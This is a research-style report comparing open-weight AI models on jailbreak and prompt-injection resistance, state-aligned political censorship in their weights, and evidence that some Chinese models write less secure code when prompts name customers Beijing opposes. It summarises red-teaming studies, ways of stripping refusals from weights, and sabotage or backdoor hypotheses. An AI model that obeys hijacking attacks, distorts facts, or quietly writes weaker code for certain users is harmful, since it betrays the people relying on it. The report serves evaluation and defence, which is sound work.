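Among the open models, Nemotron, the American one, was the hardest to jailbreak and the easiest to hijack, while DeepSeek was the easiest to jailbreak and the hardest to hijack. A company choosing a model for a public chatbot would therefore rank them differently from one choosing a model to read its email. Nemotron had scored 99 out of 100 for hijacking resistance on public benchmarks, but 11 of 12 tailored attacks then succeeded against it, so those benchmarks were a poor guide to how it would hold up.

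These results are too rough for a precise ranking. The searching agent chose different attacks for each model, one more success would move a rate by about eight points, and repeating the test would give different counts. Superagent also counted an attack as successful if forbidden material appeared in the model's visible reasoning, even if the model then refused in its final answer. This is reasonable for software that displays or stores the reasoning, but other testers don't always do it. Claude also helped run and write up the study, in which it was the baseline.

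Results for Alibaba's models can vary greatly with the version and the test. Qwen3-32B was among the weakest models in Cisco's study. In *aiXamine* (2026), a comparison from August, two models from the next generation, Qwen3.5, scored over 99 out of 100 for resistance to three kinds of jailbreak. They ranked above OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b (92) and gpt-oss-20b (88), as well as the closed Claude 4.5 (98) and GPT-5 (90). DeepSeek R1 scored 52, almost the same as OpenAI's older GPT-4o.

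The largest differences in *aiXamine* came from an attack that adapts to the model's replies. Qwen3.5's two versions scored 98 and 99 for resisting it, while Google's closed Gemini 3 scored 20 and DeepSeek R1 scored 11. The results for Nemotron and Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest that a near-perfect score on known methods may partly reflect training against those methods. Even so, Alibaba has evidently trained a downloadable model to resist attacks that succeed against some closed American systems, so Chinese developers can do this when they choose to.

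Chinese models did not consistently rank last in these tests, so a model's Chinese origin is not a good guide to how easily it can be jailbroken or hijacked. DeepSeek is the only developer whose models came close to ranking last consistently, and even they did better than Mistral and Llama in Cisco's conversation tests. Fedasiuk's proposal to require minimum safety scores on American cloud services would probably exclude several DeepSeek models, but on Cisco's figures it could just as easily exclude Llama 3.3, which Meta trained in the United States.

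### What the filters add

CAISI found the largest gaps between Chinese open-weight models and American closed ones, but it tested the two groups in different configurations. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, it accessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their hosted services. For the security tests, it left on the system-level safeguards that the public gets, including filters for particular subjects. It downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on rented servers without adding any filters.

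CAISI's test counts it in an American service's favour when a filter blocks a dangerous biology question, even if the model behind the filter would have answered. GLM-5.2 has no such filter, so some of its deficit on biology could come from that rather than from Z.ai's training. CAISI's figures can't show how much.

The configuration in the 2025 evaluation is less clear. Ticong writes that CAISI tested locally run weights rather than the vendors' services. That can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose developers have never published their weights. For these models, the 8% jailbreak rate may reflect filters as well as the models' own refusals, while for gpt-oss it would reflect only refusals.

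CAISI's choice makes sense for some decisions. A hospital choosing between paying for GPT-5.5 and running GLM-5.2 on its own machines without a filter would get roughly what CAISI tested. A hospital that adds a good filter to GLM-5.2, or rents the model from a company that filters requests, would get something better than the assessment shows. CAISI notes that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services could give different results, and Ubicloud found that Moonshot's service blocked three prompts before they reached Kimi.

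Ubicloud thinks the filters explain most of Claude's advantage over the open models, but calls this an interpretation because Superagent never tested Claude without them. Filters can't explain all differences in resistance. In Cisco's study, gpt-oss-20b had no filter, yet fewer than half as many conversational attacks succeeded against it as against Qwen3-32B. GLM-5.2, running without external safeguards, resisted every public hijacking attack.

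CAISI already has some of what it would need to separate the effect of system-level safeguards from that of the models themselves. It ran its capability tests on versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with those safeguards switched off. If it also ran its jailbreak and hijacking tests on those versions, comparing the results with and without safeguards would show how much the safeguards contribute. Comparing the results without safeguards to GLM-5.2's would be a much fairer measure of how the models themselves differ.

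Closed American models also differ widely from each other. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That seventeenfold difference is larger than the twelvefold one between DeepSeek and frontier American models in CAISI's evaluation. The tests differ, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable, but the competition results show that models from the same country can differ this much.

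The competition's organisers published 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen and failed against every closed model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that attacks which beat a robust model often work on weaker ones, but that the reverse is rare. The 95 attacks therefore suggest that Qwen was easier to hijack than the closed models, but they don't show whether an American open-weight model would have resisted them.

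### Pairs that come closer to isolating origin

A fair comparison needs one Chinese and one Western open-weight model of similar age, size and ability, with the same filters or none. The existing studies contain a few pairs that roughly fit. In Cisco's conversations, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B were almost level, at 86% and 87%. gpt-oss-20b did nine points better than GLM-4.5-Air, which came out within weeks of it in the summer of 2025. In Superagent's test, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra had similar totals, at 27 of 64 and 31 of 63. In *aiXamine*, the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 beat the similar-sized gpt-oss-120b by seven points, but it is also newer.

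Conversational attacks succeeded 80% of the time on DeepSeek V3.1 and 40% of the time on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which came out in the same month. This looks like the least favorable comparison for Chinese models. But DeepSeek V3.1 is more than 30 times larger, and OpenAI put far more visible effort into refusals. Either difference could explain the gap.

A model's age matters because developers learn from published attacks. Mistral Large 2 came out in July 2024, over a year before gpt-oss, so its last place in Cisco's ranking may be weak evidence of what Mistral can do now. But newer models don't always resist attacks better. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 2026, failed 8 of 10 hijacking cases on one of the public benchmarks in Superagent's study.

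Size can be a misleading guide to security. Multi-turn attacks in Cisco's study succeeded least often against the tiny Gemma 3 1B, but single-prompt attacks succeeded against it more often than against Phi-4, GLM or gpt-oss. Perhaps it lost track of long conversations and so failed to produce what the attacker wanted. A model too weak to complete an attacker's task will look secure in a hijacking test, but it would be just as bad at completing its owner's task. Greater ability doesn't guarantee safety either, since CAISI found no uniform relationship between capability and robustness among the competition's 13 models.

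Safety work may explain more of the difference in models' vulnerability than age or size does, but outsiders can't see what a developer spends on it, so Chang and colleagues looked at the developers' technical documents. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft described steps to make malicious retraining harder. Z.ai reported safety tests and admitted that some results left room for improvement. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't discuss safety or security in their documents.

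Attack success rates differ more by whether the developer discussed safety than by country. Conversational attacks succeed an average of 86% of the time against the three models whose developers were silent about safety, compared with 51% for the other five. That 35-point difference is three times the one between Chinese and Western models. Llama 3.3 is an exception, with a rate of 87% despite Meta's safety documentation. Meta expects the companies that use its models to add their own protections, which Chang and colleagues think explains the high rate. Eight models are too few to prove that safety work causes the difference, and a paragraph in a technical report is a crude measure of a developer's effort.

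Nationality could still matter indirectly. Two of the three silent developers are Chinese, and if Chinese companies generally put less work into refusals, a buyer who knew only a model's country of origin would have some reason to be warier of Chinese models. But the cause would be a business decision, which a developer can reverse for its next release, and the Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.2 results suggest that Alibaba and Z.ai may have done so. A buyer can learn much more by testing the model, or reading someone else's tests of it, than by knowing its country.

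### A test that would settle the question

The test should start with about six pairs of open-weight models. Each pair should have one Chinese and one Western model of similar size and ability, released within a few months of each other. Every model should come from a different developer, because models from the same developer, such as two Qwen models, share much of their training and can't count as independent evidence. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo would make a good first pair because they are close in ability and their weights came out four weeks apart. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Xiaomi could supply the other Chinese models, and Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral the other Western ones, although some of these developers have no recent release to match.

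One laboratory would run all twelve models on its own servers with the same agent software and settings. It would test each model first without a filter, to measure the weights alone, and then with the same filter around every model, to see whether a careful operator can remove any difference between the models. Running a few closed models with their filters on and off would allow comparison with CAISI's earlier results.

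The attacks should include known methods and new ones tailored to each model, with the same number of attempts and computing budget for every target. Human attackers should take part without being told which model they face. Gray Swan is already equipped to run this part. It has held its hijacking competition repeatedly since late 2025, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published with its model.

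A model can seem safe because it is useless, so the scoring has to cover both safety and usefulness. For jailbreaks, the laboratory would measure how much harmful detail each answer contains and how often the model refuses harmless questions on the same subjects. For hijacking, it would record whether the agent obeyed the attacker and whether it finished its user's work. Judges shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, and people should check a sample of the automated scores.

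If origin made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to go either way, and all six would favour the same side only once in 32 tests. Six Western wins by wide margins would therefore be good evidence that Chinese models are weaker as a group, and a second round with the next releases would show whether the difference lasts. If the laboratory also knew how much each developer spent on safety training, it could check whether the gap disappears between companies that spend similar amounts. A three-three split, with wide gaps within some pairs, would support Lorica's advice to check the exact model and ignore its country of origin.

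## Political censorship in the weights

Chinese models refuse or distort answers about Chinese politics far more often than Western ones, even on hardware that only the user controls. Western models also repeat some of the Chinese government's views, especially in Chinese. Editing a model's weights can stop the refusals fairly easily, but its answers often still give the official version of events.

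### How censorship gets into a model

Some of the censorship can come from the training text, much of which developers take from the web. China's censors have deleted a lot of writing about protests and dissidents, while state media publish their articles for free. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) compared the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, with articles that the Chinese state scripted or curated. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this material.

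When developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, they can also train it to avoid questions about Tiananmen. This can hide facts that the model has already learned. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models often gave false answers about subjects such as Falun Gong, but occasionally gave correct ones. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the reasoning DeepSeek R1 writes out before answering contained more of the relevant keywords than its final answer on nearly all of 99 heavily censored topics.

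A hosted service can also censor with a filter outside the model, and people who download the weights don't get that filter. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes how Baidu's Ernie Bot responds to certain prompts by suggesting a change of subject and erasing the conversation from the user's history.

### What Chinese law requires

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also has rules on discrimination, intellectual property and privacy, which are common in other countries' laws. Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion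 to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

Article 2 limits the rules to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A lab that only published weights for foreigners would seem to be exempt. Pan and Xu write that all Chinese language models need government approval before release, which is a broader requirement than the one in Article 2.

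But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot also run public chatbots in China, and those have to comply. If a company releases the weights of the same model it uses for its chatbot, users in other countries get a model trained to satisfy Chinese regulators.

### The study of 145 questions

Pan and Xu compared nine models in a February 2026 paper in PNAS Nexus. The Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot from 2023 and a DeepSeek model from 2025. The others were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and an "uncensored" version of Llama 2. The researchers drew 145 questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and put each question to most of the models 100 times.

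In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals.

The accuracy results were less uniform. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 8.3% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, which was within the American models' range of 6 to 10%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao.

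All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if censored Chinese text had influenced them. But this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, so training text probably can't explain the whole gap. Weaker technology probably can't explain it either, because the gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions about China.

Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and can't show that regulation caused the censorship. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the Interim Measures took effect. That fits a regulatory explanation, but the model's academic origins could also explain the low rate. Pan and Xu also queried the models through APIs, where a provider's filter could add to the refusals. Three of the four Chinese models were from 2023, and none was a Qwen or Kimi model, so the percentages are a poor guide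 to how the models people download now behave.

### CAISI's narrative test and a country swap

CAISI instead measures how often a model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. In its September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models. CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so a test only in English would have missed most of the problem.

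In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition. They changed only the city names and the word for the government in each request. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests when the city was in China, 24.0% when it was in a foreign democracy and 28.5% when it was fictional. Four American models refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy.

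The Chinese models also refused to help with organising (60%) more often than with expressing an opinion (33%). This held even when the proposed activity supported the government, which matches earlier research showing that China's censors care more about collective action than about criticism.

The swap is strong evidence that mentioning China changes how these models respond, because nothing else in the request changes. But it can't show whether the cause is in the weights, because Liu and colleagues counted a request as refused if the provider's platform blocked it. A platform filter may therefore account for some of the 86.1%. Their broader comparison was also inconclusive. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18 points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but shuffling the country labels at random would produce a difference at least that large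 24% of the time.

CAISI's 26% for Kimi, Pan and Xu's 36% for DeepSeek and the 86% from the country swap don't show that censorship is getting rapidly worse, because they measure different things. The first is a share of talking points, the second a share of factual questions refused, and the third a share of requests for practical help refused. The choice of questions matters just as much. Casademunt and colleagues generated 960 questions and kept the 100 on which one Qwen model was least accurate, which guaranteed a poor score. CAISI warns that its Kimi scores aren't directly comparable to those in its earlier DeepSeek report because it added questions between the two.

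Small changes in wording can also reverse a result. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) asked Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Bolt whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, using the simplified characters of mainland China. The probability of a yes was 91%, but it fell to 23% when the prompt called the island "the Republic of China (Taiwan)". Percentages are therefore useful for comparing models within one study, where every model gets the same questions, but not across studies.

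### Slant in Western models

The answer from Nemotron, an American model, also depended on the script. When Ko wrote the original statement in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, the probability of a yes fell from 91% in simplified characters to 6%, and in English it was 3%. Statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea showed no such gap. Training text is a likely cause, since web pages about Taiwan in simplified characters used Beijing's political vocabulary 3.7 times as often as those in traditional characters. Nvidia also lists training data generated with Chinese models, which could have contributed. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and so has a stake in the subject, but published the test items and the results for each model.

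Waight and colleagues showed experimentally that state media can have this effect. They took Llama 2, which had seen little Chinese text, and trained it further on 6,400 articles scripted by the Chinese state. When asked about China's government in Chinese, the retrained model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. Commercial models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English 69% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 88% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). Some of this could come from ordinary Chinese writing that is more patriotic.

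Western models sometimes refuse political requests too. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies, including DeepSeek. On average they refused 34% of requests to criticise the governments of countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for freer countries. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick produced all five protest flyers requested against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping. Osmonbekov reports that two of the ten, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of the requests, so a developer can avoid these refusals.

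American companies also make political choices. Waight and colleagues note that xAI admitted that a change to its Grok chatbot's software had steered it towards a particular political topic. But Chinese law requires developers to restrict political content, while the pro-Beijing slant in American models seems to be mostly an unintended result of their training data. These tests were mainly about China and other countries with restrictive speech laws, so they would not detect an American model's slant on topics such as US foreign policy.

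### Removing the censorship

The simplest way to remove refusals is "abliteration", which edits the weights to delete the internal signal that leads a model to refuse. Hobbyists publish many models altered this way. Ko compared one with the original, a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The original refused 23 of the 27 times it was asked about the events of 1989, and the edited version never refused. But the edited version still said that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, with a probability of 77% to 98% depending on the language and script, and still used official names such as "political turmoil" for the Tiananmen protests.

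This happens because abliteration targets refusal in general, not political beliefs. A more specific edit may work better. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that deleting a signal for political sensitivity produced accurate answers in three of four models, though on only 32 prompts. Casademunt and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on examples of honesty unrelated to China. The share of known facts it revealed over ten attempts per question rose from 26% to 73%. These facts must already have been in the model's weights, since the training didn't contain them. None of their techniques fully eliminated false answers.

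Censorship can also return when a retrained model is compressed to save memory. The search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove its censorship and released the result as R1-1776. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter R1-1776 model discussed Tiananmen at full precision, but that a compressed version refused ten groups of topics that the full-precision one answered. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company was serving the compressed version to customers. Anyone who removes censorship therefore has to test the exact version they will use.

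A new model trained on a Chinese model's answers may not inherit much of its censorship. The San Francisco company CTGT trained a model this way from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. The DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that there was (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*). However, CTGT tested only one pair of models, and *R1dacted* (2025) found that R1's censorship could pass imperfectly to models distilled from it.

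Operators can also override a model's political defaults without changing its weights. Ko gave the edited Qwen model four sentences of standing instructions, including a statement that Taiwan's government is sovereign, and it then rejected almost all of Beijing's claims. Because the instructions supplied the answers, this shows only that the model follows its instructions, and the opposite instructions would presumably work too.

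### A security risk or a matter of information quality

CAISI treats censorship as a possible risk to US national security. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, makes a more detailed case in *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues. The report distinguishes censorship from "information guidance", the Chinese Communist Party's policy of steering opinion by controlling what people can see. Users notice when a model refuses to answer, but they may not notice when an answer omits relevant information. The researchers tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of guidance. Licences often don't require companies to name the base model, so Europeans could get the party's views from a chatbot with a local brand. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence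 campaigns, funded the report. The study is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often guidance occurs.

Albergotti argues that CTGT's results suggest the security risk is smaller than some people believe. A false answer about Tiananmen doesn't give anyone access to the user's computer, and a company can test for such answers and use another model where they matter. None of these studies measured whether slanted answers changed what users believe, so the fear that Chinese models will gradually shift opinion abroad is plausible but untested.

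For most businesses, censorship is a problem of information quality. A retailer that uses Qwen to sort returns has little reason to care what the model says about Xi Jinping, but a bank that asks it about risks in China's property market does. CTGT's founder says such worries make financial firms hesitant to use these models. Censorship becomes a security problem when a foreign ministry uses the model to summarise reports about the Taiwan Strait, because a slanted summary could lead to a bad decision that benefits Beijing, whether or not anyone planned it. It would be a security problem for many more users if political topics in a prompt also made a model write less secure code.

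## Whether the code gets weaker for customers Beijing opposes

Tests by three companies suggest that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt names a customer or topic that Beijing dislikes. The best-documented gaps are around 10 percentage points, with wide margins of error, and no outside team has reproduced any of them. Nobody has published a test of whether Western models write less secure code for Chinese customers. Both Chinese and Western models often write insecure code for neutral customers too.

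### Tibet, Falun Gong and DeepSeek-R1

The first evidence came from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike ran the full 671-billion-parameter R1 without the filters that DeepSeek's app might add, so the behaviour it saw came from the weights.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. They described the customer in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The plainest version described the model only as a helpful assistant that generates code. Others added that the code was for a financial institution, a company based in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. The researchers ran every task five times with each of 121 versions, which gave 30,250 answers per model. A second language model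 graded the answers on a five-point scale. It was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code, measured against a human analyst's grades for 85 of the answers.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when no customer was named and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%, or 8 percentage points.

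Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs and 19% is 47 or 48. The standard formula gives a 95% interval for the difference (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) of 1 to 16 points. But the Tibetan gap seems to be the largest among about 120 comparisons with the plain prompt, and chance would produce one or two gaps of that size. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Falun Gong or Uyghurs. That pattern is more convincing than the Tibetan result alone, although CrowdStrike doesn't give the rates behind it.

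In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for Uyghurs, using several of the sensitive terms at once. R1 built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page but never added login checks, so anyone could open that page and read users' data. The site had severe flaws in every repetition, and 35% of the versions stored passwords insecurely. The same request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

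One attempt to reproduce the study's result failed, as gersonkroiz reported in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Even a prompt that tied the customer to a "Falun Gong terrorist group" had no clear effect. However, the grader in one of these experiments marked 85% of R1's code as vulnerable when the prompt mentioned no sensitive topic, which left little room for that rate to rise. The team also had no security background and had to guess at details that CrowdStrike hadn't published. The failed attempt is therefore weak evidence against the effect. The gap between 19% and 85% also shows how much these rates depend on what a grader counts as vulnerable.

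The grader could also create a gap by itself. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested how well Meta's Llama models find flaws in existing code. Llama 3.3 caught 52% of the vulnerable C and C++ samples with a neutral prompt, but only 11% when the prompt described the code favorably. If R1's programs for Tibetan customers mentioned Tibet in their comments or variable names, those mentions could have affected CrowdStrike's grader in a similar way. The human check of 85 answers was too small to rule that out.

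### American agencies and four Chinese models

CrowdStrike mainly tested mentions of groups and places that Beijing treats as internal political threats. In May 2026, Booz Allen tested whether naming an American government customer would have the same effect. For example, it asked each model to build an administrator's console, once without naming a customer and once "for a U.S. government agency". It combined results from automated code scanners, pattern matching and a language model's review into a vulnerability score. In a separate test, it asked for tools that American agencies might use against China, such as software to detect Chinese state hackers.

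| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government customer | Share of China-related US government tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

The result mostly reflects Qwen, whose change was much larger than the other models'. Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of the five, below Claude's, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Some later accounts do not distinguish Kimi from Qwen. For example, an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) lists Kimi among the models that wrote significantly worse code for the US government.

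Booz Allen's main report cites more than 2,800 trials, but far fewer of them measure code security. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* lists 3,389 runs across all experiments, of which analysts scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. The company attributes the difference to refusals. If the scored programs were split evenly, each model would have about 200, spread across several tasks and up to 27 descriptions of the customer. The company repeated key tests up to 15 times, but it gives neither the number of programs behind Qwen's 130% increase nor a margin of error. If each side of that comparison had only a few dozen programs, a handful of very bad ones could account for much of the increase.

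The appendix also says that every Chinese developer's model refused all the China-related tasks while accepting identical tasks about Russia, which contradicts DeepSeek's 8% refusal rate in the main results. The Russian versions are still a useful control, since a model that refused all military work would have refused both.

It isn't clear how much of the effect came from the weights. Booz Allen's report says the trials used both online services and locally hosted copies, but a company representative told Fox News that the team accessed the Chinese models online. If so, a provider's filters or hidden instructions could have caused some of it.

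Outside experts disagreed about the study. Lukasz Olejnik, a senior research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the published evidence was not enough to verify the causal claims or to generalise them to Chinese models as a class. Lennart Heim, an AI researcher formerly at RAND, found the study credible but thought the difference was "probably not that large in practice".

### One app for different customers

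Hirundo, a company that sells modified versions of AI models, ran a more tightly controlled experiment in October 2026. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how the company repeatedly asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service, where users register, log in and store a private text. Only the customer named in the system prompt changed. The model built 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. It built another 380 as neutral comparisons, half with no customer named and half for a football fan club.

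The task came from BaxBench, a public benchmark that starts each app and attacks it with ready-made exploits. An app counted as exploitable if at least one attack worked, so no language model had to judge the code. Hirundo ran the model itself, so no online provider could have added hidden instructions.

Attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps for the US contractor and 59% of those for the Chinese one, a difference of 11 percentage points, according to anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Luria says the American customer's app was 19% more likely to be hackable. This is also correct, because 70 is 19% larger than 59, but a reader could easily mistake it for a difference of 19 points.

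If the percentages cover all 190 apps in each group, they correspond to 133 and 112 exploitable apps. The standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 190) + (0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 190), or 4.9 points. The 95% interval runs from about 1 to 21 points, so the true gap could be trivial or almost twice the reported 11 points.

The 190 apps are all those the model wrote, including any that didn't work, but Hirundo attacked only the ones that ran. If it also left the others out of its percentages, the groups were smaller and the interval is wider. With fewer than about 144 working apps in each group, the interval would include zero. The published percentages fit whole numbers of apps out of 190, but also out of many smaller totals, so they don't show whether any apps were left out.

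Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. Even if the customer's name made no difference to any of them, there would be a 43% chance that at least one showed a gap significant at the usual 5% level. A fresh set of apps would remove this bias from the estimate for the chosen task, but the gap on a typical task would probably still be smaller. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much worse Qwen's code for an American contractor is on average.

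Hirundo reported two other gaps. Nearly half of the apps for the Hong Kong group let any logged-in user read everyone's private texts, compared with about a third of those for neutral customers. Even when the prompt also told the model to follow good security practice, 74% of the apps for the US contractor were exploitable, compared with 59% for neutral customers. With only 70 apps for the contractor and 140 for neutral customers, the 95% confidence interval for this 15-point gap runs from about 2 to 28 points.

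These three results use different comparison groups and two definitions of failure. Four kinds of customer and two kinds of flaw allow 12 pairwise comparisons, even before Hirundo added the security instruction, so some gaps would probably appear by chance. The comparison between the two defence contractors is the most informative, because only the country differs. The Hong Kong group differs from a football club in its politics, its purpose and its need for secrecy, and any of these could affect the code.

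Hirundo's result for Qwen points in the same direction as Booz Allen's, which gives it some support. But Hirundo's 19% and Booz Allen's 130% are not comparable. Booz Allen scored the flaws in the code, while Hirundo counted the apps an attacker could break into, regardless of how many holes each had. Booz Allen also compared the American customer with no customer specified, while Hirundo's 19% is relative to a Chinese customer.

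### What could cause the gaps

The studies found a much less specific pattern than one would expect if someone at a Chinese developer had trained a model to sabotage Beijing's opponents. One would expect sabotage to have a narrow trigger, produce flaws that an attacker could rely on, and have little effect on customers whom no Chinese agency wants to hack. Qwen's apps for the Chinese contractor were already exploitable 59% of the time, so raising the rate to 70% for an American one would gain an attacker little and risk exposing the developer. In Booz Allen's webinar about its study, *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, one of the study's researchers compares the code to a castle wall with weaker mortar but no secret gate.

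CrowdStrike thinks deliberate training is unlikely, and Heim called it "pretty implausible". Luria describes the two earlier studies as early evidence of backdoors, but neither study found one. Hirundo says in its appendix that its experiment can't determine whether anyone created the gap on purpose. A careful saboteur might prefer flaws that look like ordinary carelessness, so these results can't rule out intent either.

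CrowdStrike suggests that the weaker code is a side effect of political training. If a developer trains a model to treat Falun Gong as bad, the model may learn to associate the name with bad behaviour in general, including bad programming. This would be an example of what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject unexpectedly changes a model's behaviour on other subjects. If this is the cause, models with stronger political training should show larger gaps in code quality, and removing that training should shrink them.

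Hirundo retrained Qwen3-Coder to forget its pro-Beijing tendencies, and none of the three gaps was statistically significant afterwards. Luria concludes that the political training caused them. However, a gap can lose its significance without changing much. Even if the 11-point gap between the two contractors fell to zero, the margin of error on the change would be about 13 points, so that comparison couldn't show whether the gap had disappeared or stayed the same. All three gaps shrank, which is better evidence for Luria's conclusion, although two of them involve the same American customer. A useful control would be a copy of Qwen retrained for the same length of time to forget something unrelated to politics.

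CrowdStrike also tested a version of Llama that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and it often showed stronger biases than R1. This result also fits the political explanation. The American base model may have acquired the effect through training on R1's answers.

Booz Allen's results give less support to the idea that political training weakens the code. MiniMax refused the most China-related tasks, but Qwen's code changed the most. Kimi refused four times as often as DeepSeek, and its code didn't get worse at all. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, and a refusal rate is only a rough measure of political training. Still, the Kimi result shows that a model can apply Beijing's political rules and write equally secure code for an American agency.

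In the webinar, Booz Allen's researchers suggested a more mundane explanation. When a prompt mentioned a federal agency, some models produced 70 to 150 lines of reasoning about what Chinese policy allowed and then wrote worse code, perhaps because the extra reasoning interfered with the coding. This is hard to check for Qwen3-Coder, which showed the largest change but revealed only part of its reasoning. One of the appendix's examples also has little to do with China. When asked for air-defence software, MiniMax quoted a rule against helping with military work but wrote the program anyway, with six references to nonexistent software packages.

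Finally, the gaps could come from ordinary associations in the training data. Public code for a government agency differs from public code for a fan club, and a model that imitates both may write differently for each. Western models would then have gaps too, between types of organisation as well as between countries. Customers with a bad reputation everywhere might also get worse code. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, an earlier account of CrowdStrike's research in Tom's Hardware, reports that DeepSeek's code for an Islamic State computer system had nearly twice as many flaws as usual. Washington opposes Islamic State at least as strongly as Beijing does, so loyalty to China explains that result poorly.

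This explanation has some support from Hirundo's retrained model, which still wrote significantly worse code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer in one comparison. Hirundo interprets this as a shift in what the model responds to, from the customer's country to the type of organisation.

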